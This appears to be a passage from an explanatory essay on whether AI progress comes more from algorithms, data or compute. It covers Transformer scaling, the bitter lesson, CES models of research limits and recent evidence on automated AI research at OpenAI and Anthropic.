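To match a Transformer trained with compute *C*, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093 / 0.067), or about C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4 times for each tenfold increase in compute.

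Another scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between bigger networks and more training text. Researchers at OpenAI recommended in 2020 that most extra compute should go into bigger networks. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found that network size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. Following the old rule wastes more compute at larger scales. The new rule partly corrected a mistake that came in part from experiments on models that were too small.

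Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the leading training runs of 2025, which they put at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and estimate a total efficiency gain of 21,400 times over an LSTM. The switch to the Transformer contributes a factor of 846, a better balance between model size and amount of training text contributes a factor of nearly 10, and all the other improvements together contribute a factor of only about 2.5.

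The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the final figure is extrapolated across more than six powers of ten. In the revised analysis, the total gain by 2023 is 3,360 times, about half the original 6,930. If the gap between the two exponents changes by a quarter and the result measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP stays fixed, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. The LSTM might also have done better with more work. Researchers spent years learning how to scale up Transformers, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs.

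Even if the totals are far off, a yearly rate of software progress is hard to interpret when the gain from better software grows with compute. If developers train the same modern design with more compute every year, its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays the same. Much of the apparently steady progress from new ideas may come from applying two old ideas with more and more hardware.

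Scale can't explain all of the progress. Ho points out that AI models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the more likely reason.

### Better data under the name of better algorithms

Beren Millidge argues for the importance of data in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has nearly the same architecture and training method as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better, which Millidge attributes to its training data. Llama 2 learned mostly from web pages with little filtering, while Qwen3 was also trained on vast amounts of artificially produced mathematics, code and questions, chosen to teach the skills that people test. He estimates that Surge AI and Scale AI, two companies that supply such data, each take in around $1 billion a year.

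He says he is relying on experience rather than detailed evidence. He proposed settling the matter by training an old recipe and a new one, each on both old and new data with the same compute, to see where the gains came from.

In September 2026 Patel and Han published a test of this kind, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of text, then trained models on the combinations of recipe and text with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data improved results as much as using 12 times the compute, while moving from the 2019 recipe, GPT-2, to the 2025 one, OLMo-2, improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

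This result can be reconciled with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that a new architecture mattered most. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the test began after the biggest change had happened. Patel and Han also used the best balance of network size and text for every combination, which removes the gain from Chinchilla scaling. The factor of 3.7 from everything else is about as modest as Gundlach and colleagues' results would suggest.

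If Patel and Han's two gains, 12 times from new data and 3.7 times from a new recipe, were independent, changing both should be worth about 44 times as much compute. They measured a combined gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, so the new recipe adds a factor of only 1.25 once the data is new. Patel and Han conclude that the gains are mostly independent because adding a data effect and a recipe effect accounts for 88% of the variation in test scores. That conclusion is reasonable for scores, but it doesn't carry over to compute. Noise in the tests could explain part of the gap between 44 and 15.

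The experiment used about a fifty-millionth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Small networks have little capacity, so they benefit greatly from carefully selected text, whereas a large network can learn from almost any useful text and may run short of data if developers filter too strictly. The results also depend on the choice of tests. A collection containing code, patents and medical papers did worse than a much smaller set of ordinary web pages, which is unsurprising because most of the test questions are in everyday English. A programming test might have reversed that result.

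Some progress credited to data also comes from uncounted compute. Developers often use a large model to produce training material for a smaller one, a technique called distillation. According to Epoch AI, an early example called DistilBERT kept 97% of the original model's ability with 3% of its training compute. This apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency comes from leaving out the compute used to train the original.

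Millidge saw the need for so much specially made data as a reason to expect AGI later. He reasoned that if experts must write out examples for one skill after another, the models still lack the core learning ability that an AGI would need. Sutskever would probably agree. Hanson's view would instead suggest that building intelligence simply involves supplying content piece by piece. The measurements fit both views, because they show that better data helped but not whether a better learner could have managed with less data.

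### Sutton's bitter lesson

The best-known argument that past progress came mostly from hardware is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton wrote that AI researchers had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs. This helped for a while and satisfied the researchers, but simpler methods that made better use of growing computing power eventually outperformed these programs. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He recommended concentrating on search and learning, two general methods that keep improving as computing power increases.

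Sutton's essay compares kinds of software, since search and learning are software too. His argument therefore doesn't need the claim that clever algorithms are worth a factor of two or less. *Measuring hardware overhang* takes the essay to mean this, but the paper's own chess results clearly contradict it.

The usual reply is that people had to discover the methods that scale. The LSTM is also a general learning method, and in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues it improves with compute, but more slowly than the Transformer. A developer who had followed Sutton's advice without the Transformer would therefore have got much less for the same money. Patel and Han make a related point in defence of model research. They think its main value was to make larger amounts of compute usable at all, because big training runs tend to become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow. An improvement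 that prevents these problems may show almost no benefit in a small experiment.

Go programs are a good test of the disagreement. A reader of Christiano's post pointed out that KataGo, a neural network program, plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core, even when it hardly searches ahead. Programs from before neural networks couldn't reach that level on large computing clusters, so software made nearly all the difference for running the program. The reader nevertheless gave most of the credit to hardware, since the underlying ideas were fairly old and became practical only when computers could train such large networks. That seems right too, but for training the program.

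Neural networks also do relatively badly on old machines. In hippke's tests on a 1990s processor, the neural chess program Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to play at the same level, and it was harder to get running. A programmer with a PC from 1995 would have been right to prefer the hand-built methods. Sutton's lesson is good advice about what to work on when compute is growing fast, but it doesn't follow that the scalable method was always better.

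### Dividing the credit

When software and hardware simply multiply, it is easy to divide the credit. If each becomes 100 times better, the total gain is 10,000, and each supplied two of its four powers of ten. That works only if the software gain is the same on every machine. In the SAT experiment it wasn't, so the answer depends on which improvement one counts first:

| Order of counting | Problems credited to hardware | Problems credited to software |
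|---|---|---|
| Hardware first | 20 (16%) | 102 (84%) |
| Software first | 89 (73%) | 33 (27%) |

Averaging the two orders gives hardware 45% and software 55%, but this splits the credit for the 69 problems that needed both improvements only by convention. No further measurement would show which of those problems should be credited to hardware.

The Transformer's gains are also hard to divide between software and hardware. Its advantage over the LSTM was 26 times in the larger of the measured comparisons and may be hundreds of times in the leading training runs. That increase could be credited to hardware, because without more compute the advantage would have stayed at 26 times, or to the Transformer's design, because an LSTM on the same chips would have gained none of it.

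If computers had not improved after 1999, solver developers could still have raised the score from 73 to 106, assuming they could have written the same programs without faster machines. If software had stopped improving instead, faster computers would have raised the score to 93.

The answer for the next step can be different again, depending on the program. Grasp gained almost nothing from a much faster computer, so it was limited by software. MapleSat19 solved barely more problems than Grasp on the 1999 machine but 118 more than that on a new one, so it was limited by hardware. A laboratory that used Grasp to test the value of faster computers would have concluded that they were hardly worth buying.

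## Whether better algorithms can be found without more computing power

MapleSat19 and the Transformer show the benefit of better software once it exists, but not what it takes to find it. Research on algorithms needs people, or AI systems that can do their work, to come up with ideas and turn them into programs. It also needs compute for experiments. Nobody can reliably predict on paper whether an idea will help, so researchers usually have to train a network with it to find out.

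How far thought can replace experiments matters much more now that AI systems do part of the research. A company that had automated its research could soon have millions of artificial researchers but the same number of chips. If those researchers could make rapid progress with the chips they had, the result could be a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more hardware. If every idea needed a big experiment, most of the new researchers would be waiting for computing time.

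### A formula for thought and experiments

Economists describe cases like this with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [a × L^r + (1 − a) × K^r]^(1/r)

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *L* is research labour (human or artificial) and *K* is the compute available for experiments. All three are measured relative to today, so each starts at 1. The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, is how much labour matters at the start: 1% more labour raises the pace by about *a*%. The number *r* sets how easily one input can replace the other, and

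elasticity of substitution = 1 / (1 − r)

When *r* is close to 0, the two inputs, researchers and compute, multiply. When it is very negative, progress depends only on the scarcer one. When *r* is above 0, adding researchers could speed up progress without limit, even with no compute.

Now hold compute at 1, set *a* to 0.5 and let labour grow without limit. If *r* is negative, *L*^*r* shrinks towards zero, so

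Y → [0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1]^(1/r) = 2^(−1/r)

At *r* = −0.2 the limit is 2⁵, or 32. At *r* = −1 it is 2, so an unlimited supply of researchers could only double the pace. The formula also shows how quickly progress approaches the limit:

| Research labour | r close to 0 | r = −0.2 | r = −0.4 | r = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 3.2 times the pace | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
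| 1 million times | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 32 | 5.7 | 2 |

The four cases are not very different with ten times the labour, but they differ by a factor of 500 with a million times the labour. The effects of small changes in labour are therefore a poor guide to the effect of an enormous one.

The limit also depends on compute's weight, 1 − *a*, and equals (1 − *a*)^(1/*r*). Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research budgets on compute. In a competitive market, that share should equal compute's weight, which lowers the limit at *r* = −0.2 from 32 to about 7.6. A company at the limit would still make progress, but more slowly if good ideas became harder to find.

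### Whether factories are a good guide

Epoch AI's case for a strong limit starts with evidence from the rest of the economy. One study estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7, which corresponds to an *r* of about −0.4. Epoch AI argued that a limit this strong would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold, but acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate for AI research. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that scale-dependent innovations strengthen the case, because they bring little benefit without a lot of compute.

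Ho and Whitfill show that progress could fizzle out even if the inputs multiply and there is no fixed limit. By their estimates, OpenAI's compute was growing about 3.7 times a year after late 2022 and its staff about 2.3 times, while software efficiency was growing about threefold. In natural logarithms these rates are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1, so

return to research = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.95

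A return of 1 would mean that doubling both inputs doubles software efficiency. Automated researchers add only labour, which has a third of the weight, so the return falls to about 0.3. Doubling labour alone would raise efficiency by about 25%, but an explosion needs efficiency to at least double, since twice the efficiency lets a company run about twice as many artificial researchers on the same chips. Ho and Whitfill warn that their figures leave out academic research, whose inputs probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise the return.

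Tom Davidson argues against a strong limit in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists' estimates of *r* range from about −1.2 to −0.15, but they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, and they measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. Over longer periods, firms find new ways to use whichever input is plentiful, and *r* moves closer to zero. Davidson thinks artificial researchers could reorganise their work like this within days or weeks. In an extreme case, enough of them could replace compute entirely by doing an experiment's arithmetic in their heads, though this example is less helpful than it looks because the researchers would be running on computers.

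Davidson also argues that progress is limited by the number of experiments researchers can run, not by compute itself. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic could reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and those models keep growing. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world's chips can run has fallen over the past decade, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, yet software progress has not slowed. This is probably his best argument, though nobody has measured past software progress accurately enough to detect a slowdown.

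Finally, he finds the limits implausibly low. Abundant researchers could design better experiments, stop the failing ones early and make every part of the code more efficient. In a survey, eight AI researchers guessed how much progress would speed up if everyone in the field were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. Their median answer was a factor of six, which is already above the limit of 5.7 for *r* = −0.4. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that the manufacturing figure doesn't fit what researchers believe about their own work.

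Davidson concludes that *r* is most likely between −0.2 and 0, in which case compute would hardly limit the early stages of an explosion but could well stop it later. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute would rise 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. Epoch AI and Davidson may therefore disagree less about the outcome than their arguments suggest.

### What four companies spent

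Measuring the elasticity in AI research itself would be better than using estimates from factories. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to do this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The more easily a company can replace researchers with compute, the more its compute per employee should rise in response.

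When wages rose 1% relative to the price of compute, the companies bought about 2.6% more compute per employee, an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, compute and employees can replace each other so easily that the formula sets no upper limit on output.

Whitfill and Wu then assumed that an experiment is useful only if it is close in size to the company's largest models, or a fixed fraction of their size. Training runs had grown so fast that each such experiment became more expensive even as the price of an operation fell. They estimated the elasticity at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

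So data from the same companies and years support opposite answers, and with only 27 observations, they are too weak to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of frontier-sized experiments is the same every year, but the estimate near zero depends on changes in that number. The assumed ratio is also very different from Denain and Wu's estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

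The estimate of 2.58 is also uncertain, because companies may have bought more compute for reasons other than its price. Investors were offering them vast sums, and larger models were working well. Whitfill and Wu interpret both results with caution.

A more basic difficulty is that compute and software have improved together. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) study the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, which has grown exponentially since 2019, as has compute. In their model, investment in compute drives algorithmic progress, so a slowdown in compute growth would proportionally slow the growth in task length. The model is reasonable for forecasting if the past relationship holds, but it assumes that a software-only explosion can't happen, so it can't be evidence against one.

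### The compute behind 36 improvements

Another approach is to add up the compute researchers used to make their discoveries. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, lists 36 innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used in pretraining, the long initial stage of training on text. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the total FLOP in its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

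The experiments in the Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of the compute used to train Grok 4. They ran on a single machine with eight chips, fewer than the 64 that Sutskever mentioned. A quarter of the innovations needed hardly any operations, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and can be checked without training a model. These innovations can still need a lot of hardware. One of them, ZeRO, spreads training over many chips, and its developers tested it on a cluster about as powerful as 50 H100s.

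Barnett then asks which innovations researchers could have developed under a strict cap on compute. Limiting each project to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of them, as would limiting each project to eight H100 chips. Even these estimates may overstate the effect of a cap, because researchers who knew about it might have managed with less compute.

These figures support Sutskever's view that proving an idea takes little hardware, but they leave out much of the computing power used. Published papers rarely describe the failed attempts, and testing fifty ideas to find the next Transformer takes far more computing power than testing only the one that succeeds. Barnett also doesn't count the earlier research that an idea built on or the later tests that showed it worked in large models.

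The cost of developing new algorithms is also rising. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the amount grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while the computing power that a dollar buys grew by a factor of only about 1.3. If the trend continues, the median innovation in this group will take 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, close to what Carlsmith's central estimate implies for a human upbringing. This may be because discoveries that need little compute are running out, or only because researchers who have more chips use them.

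### From small models to large ones

A fixed stock of chips can support a great deal of research if small experiments reliably show what will work in large models. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that they don't do so for the most valuable innovations, whose benefits appear only with a lot of compute. He and his colleagues tested several innovations on a small version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three that help at any size were together equivalent to 3.5 times the compute. Josephson estimates the gains from compute-dependent innovations at 10 to 50 times or more, and attributes perhaps 99% of all past gains to them.

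His clearest example is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mostly on small models, where it looked unimportant because memory was not a problem. It became valuable when models grew. An artificial researcher that could run only small experiments might have discarded the method, unless it could work out from theory that memory would run short, which doesn't seem too difficult.

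The Transformer fits his argument less well, and it matters much more because it and its derivatives made up nearly all the compute-dependent advances he found. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, its advantage over the older design was already growing at amounts of compute that a single modern chip could supply. So researchers can find an innovation with little compute even if they need huge computers to get most of its benefit. However, Gundlach and colleagues already knew which design to test and how to train it.

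Small experiments can also mislead, as they did with the rule that Chinchilla scaling replaced. In reply to Davidson, Josephson points out that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, which would have been an enormous amount of computing power a few years ago. Progress may have continued despite fewer frontier-sized experiments because medium-sized ones had become large enough. If so, freezing compute would eventually remove that advantage.

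### Looking for what big computers can use

Researchers may have found so many methods that work best at large scale because they expected large computers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start with a simple model in which algorithms are useful only if there is enough compute to exploit them:

capability = min(A, T) × T

*A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *A* is 50 and *T* is 10, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Doubling *A* leaves capability at 100, but doubling *T* raises it to 20 × 20 = 400. If capability worked this way, a million artificial researchers on fixed hardware would soon stop making progress.

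But Cunningham and colleagues point out that this pattern could be a result of how fast compute was growing when the research was done. While compute was growing severalfold each year, methods that made the most of small training runs would soon be obsolete, because researchers would soon have the larger machines that other methods needed. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have good reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as some academic groups already do. Economists call this directed technical change. Barnett similarly argues that caps could push researchers towards systems that need less compute.

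This is a good reason not to assume that the past pattern would hold for a company with fixed hardware, but it doesn't show that equally valuable small-scale methods exist. The human brain is some evidence that they do, if it really uses about 10²⁴ FLOP while a person grows up, but evolution's search for its design took a lot of computation.

### Chinese laboratories and restricted chips

American export controls have given researchers in China a reason to look for such methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. If thought could easily replace experiments, talented researchers with a tenth of the compute should be able to keep up or even move ahead.

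Some companies with less computing power have stayed fairly close to the leaders. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, about an eleventh of what Meta used for the largest Llama 3.1. DeepSeek's chips also had slower connections than Meta's. Its reasoning model R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, perhaps a tenth of what OpenAI used for the comparable o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess. DeepSeek also developed 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, although companies tend to cite their own work.

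But according to Josephson, DeepSeek gained most from changes that work best at large scale. One of them splits the network into many parts and uses only a few for each word. So scarcity made DeepSeek more efficient but did not lead to the small-scale methods that Cunningham and colleagues imagine. The scarcity may not have been severe enough to produce them, since DeepSeek could still train a model with 671 billion adjustable numbers.

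The comparison is only a partial natural experiment, because Chinese companies can learn from American ones. After OpenAI's o1 showed that reasoning models were possible, several other companies produced their own within months. Companies can also train on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Epoch AI guesses that this kind of copying can reduce the compute needed severalfold, but not tenfold. A company that keeps up this way hasn't shown that discoveries take little compute, because another company may have run the experiments.

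Epoch AI notes that scaling laws, reasoning models and language models based on the Transformer all came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute. It takes this as a sign that compute helps companies find ideas as well as use them. But these companies also had more money to spend on staff, so we can't separate the effect of compute from that of talent. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as at DeepSeek after adjusting for living costs.

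Companies that copy others should be able to skip some experiments and use more of their compute for final training runs. MiniMax does use a larger share for them than OpenAI, but Z.ai's share is barely larger than OpenAI's. MiniMax's higher share may also depend on its video models. Denain and Wu find that it falls from 23% to about 12%, close to Z.ai's, when those models are not counted in the final training runs. Even companies that follow others apparently still think most of their research compute is best used for something other than the final run.

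### Sutskever's age of research

In his 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could get better results at fairly low risk by adding compute and data to a known recipe. He thought the field had returned to an age of research, "just with big computers", because he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what the models could do.

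The spending figures don't fit these periods well. In 2024, near the end of Sutskever's age of scaling, most of OpenAI's research and development compute went to work other than final training runs, so the company had not stopped experimenting. Sutskever could reply that most of those experiments refined the existing recipe, and that the search for a new one has hardly begun.

Sutskever's claim also doesn't settle whether compute limits the search for better algorithms. An age of research would need fewer chips than an age of scaling only if researchers can recognise a good idea in a small experiment. Barnett's figures suggest that they often can, but multi-query attention shows how they might miss one. Sutskever's company has less compute than its largest rivals, which gives him an interest in thinking that ideas matter more, though he may have founded it because he already thought so.

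### When AI systems do the research

The best new evidence comes from companies that have begun to automate their own research. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks.

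Most of the ideas still came from people. According to Infobae, OpenAI's researchers credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of those working on pretraining said they had developed ideas with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. So agents have mostly added labour for running experiments, and are just starting to help choose what to try.

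This labour requires compute. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, which is more than a junior research scientist earns in a day. Cunningham and colleagues cite an earlier OpenAI statement that the share of research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Chips that run agents can't run experiments at the same time, so the company has to divide its compute between *L* and *K*. A software explosion on fixed hardware would require the same division on a much larger scale.

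OpenAI also asked its research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. The survey covered 101 people, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If both losses would slow the work equally, and if compute and labour multiply, the answers imply a weight for each:

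0.7^(1 − a) = 0.6^a, so 1 − a ≈ 0.59

Compute's weight would be 59%, at the bottom of the range that Ho and Whitfill derived from spending. At *r* = −0.2, the pace could then never exceed about 14 times today's. This is a lot to infer from a hypothetical question, but two very different methods both indicate that researchers value compute at least as much as colleagues.

OpenAI expects compute to matter more as automation removes other obstacles, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but the company had both more agents and more chips by then, so outsiders cannot tell which caused the record.

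#### A twofold acceleration at Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic in more depth. In November it estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, converts this into a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times. The estimate surprised the forecasters. They all now think AI able to replace a company's human researchers, even the best in the world, will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. The most confident of them had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029.

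Faster research has to be traced to its cause here, because a company that doubles its chips would also speed up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is a doubling of pace that is plausibly due to automated research rather than faster growth in compute. She thinks the company has already crossed it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic removed the detailed analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't check the part that bears most directly on compute.

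A speed-up of 1.7 times is also weak evidence about where the limit lies. Suppose agents have made research labour four times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported roughly this figure in a survey, though it is probably too high. With equal weights and fixed compute, the formula then gives a speed-up of 2.0 times if the inputs multiply, 1.9 times at *r* = −0.2 and 1.6 times at *r* = −1. All three are compatible with METR's estimate. Only a much larger speed-up, without a matching increase in chips, would rule out a low limit.

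Cunningham and colleagues had reached a more cautious conclusion in September. They calculated how much research productivity would have to improve for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or compute. The answer was about 15% for each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported had come over 16 points, which gives

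4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or about 9% a point. That was below the threshold even with a probably inflated figure, but it is an average since early 2025, and they thought the true value was rising. METR's later estimate suggests that they were right about the direction.

They also describe an experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding more at about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The agents seem to have stalled because they ran out of easy ideas, not because they lacked compute for experiments. This suggests that progress was limited by the quality of the research labour, which adding more of the same agents would not improve.

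The AI Futures Project nevertheless treats limiting compute as an effective way to slow research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies limit the share of their compute that goes into making AI more capable. In their example, a company spends 64% of its compute on such research. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. The cap would reduce both experiments and the number of agents, so the estimate doesn't show which matters more.

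Ho and Whitfill propose a direct test, which is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare what they discover. Automated researchers would make this easier, since a company could give copies of the same agent different numbers of chips. The results would still leave some doubt about the largest models, because checking whether a discovery works at that scale requires a training run of that size.
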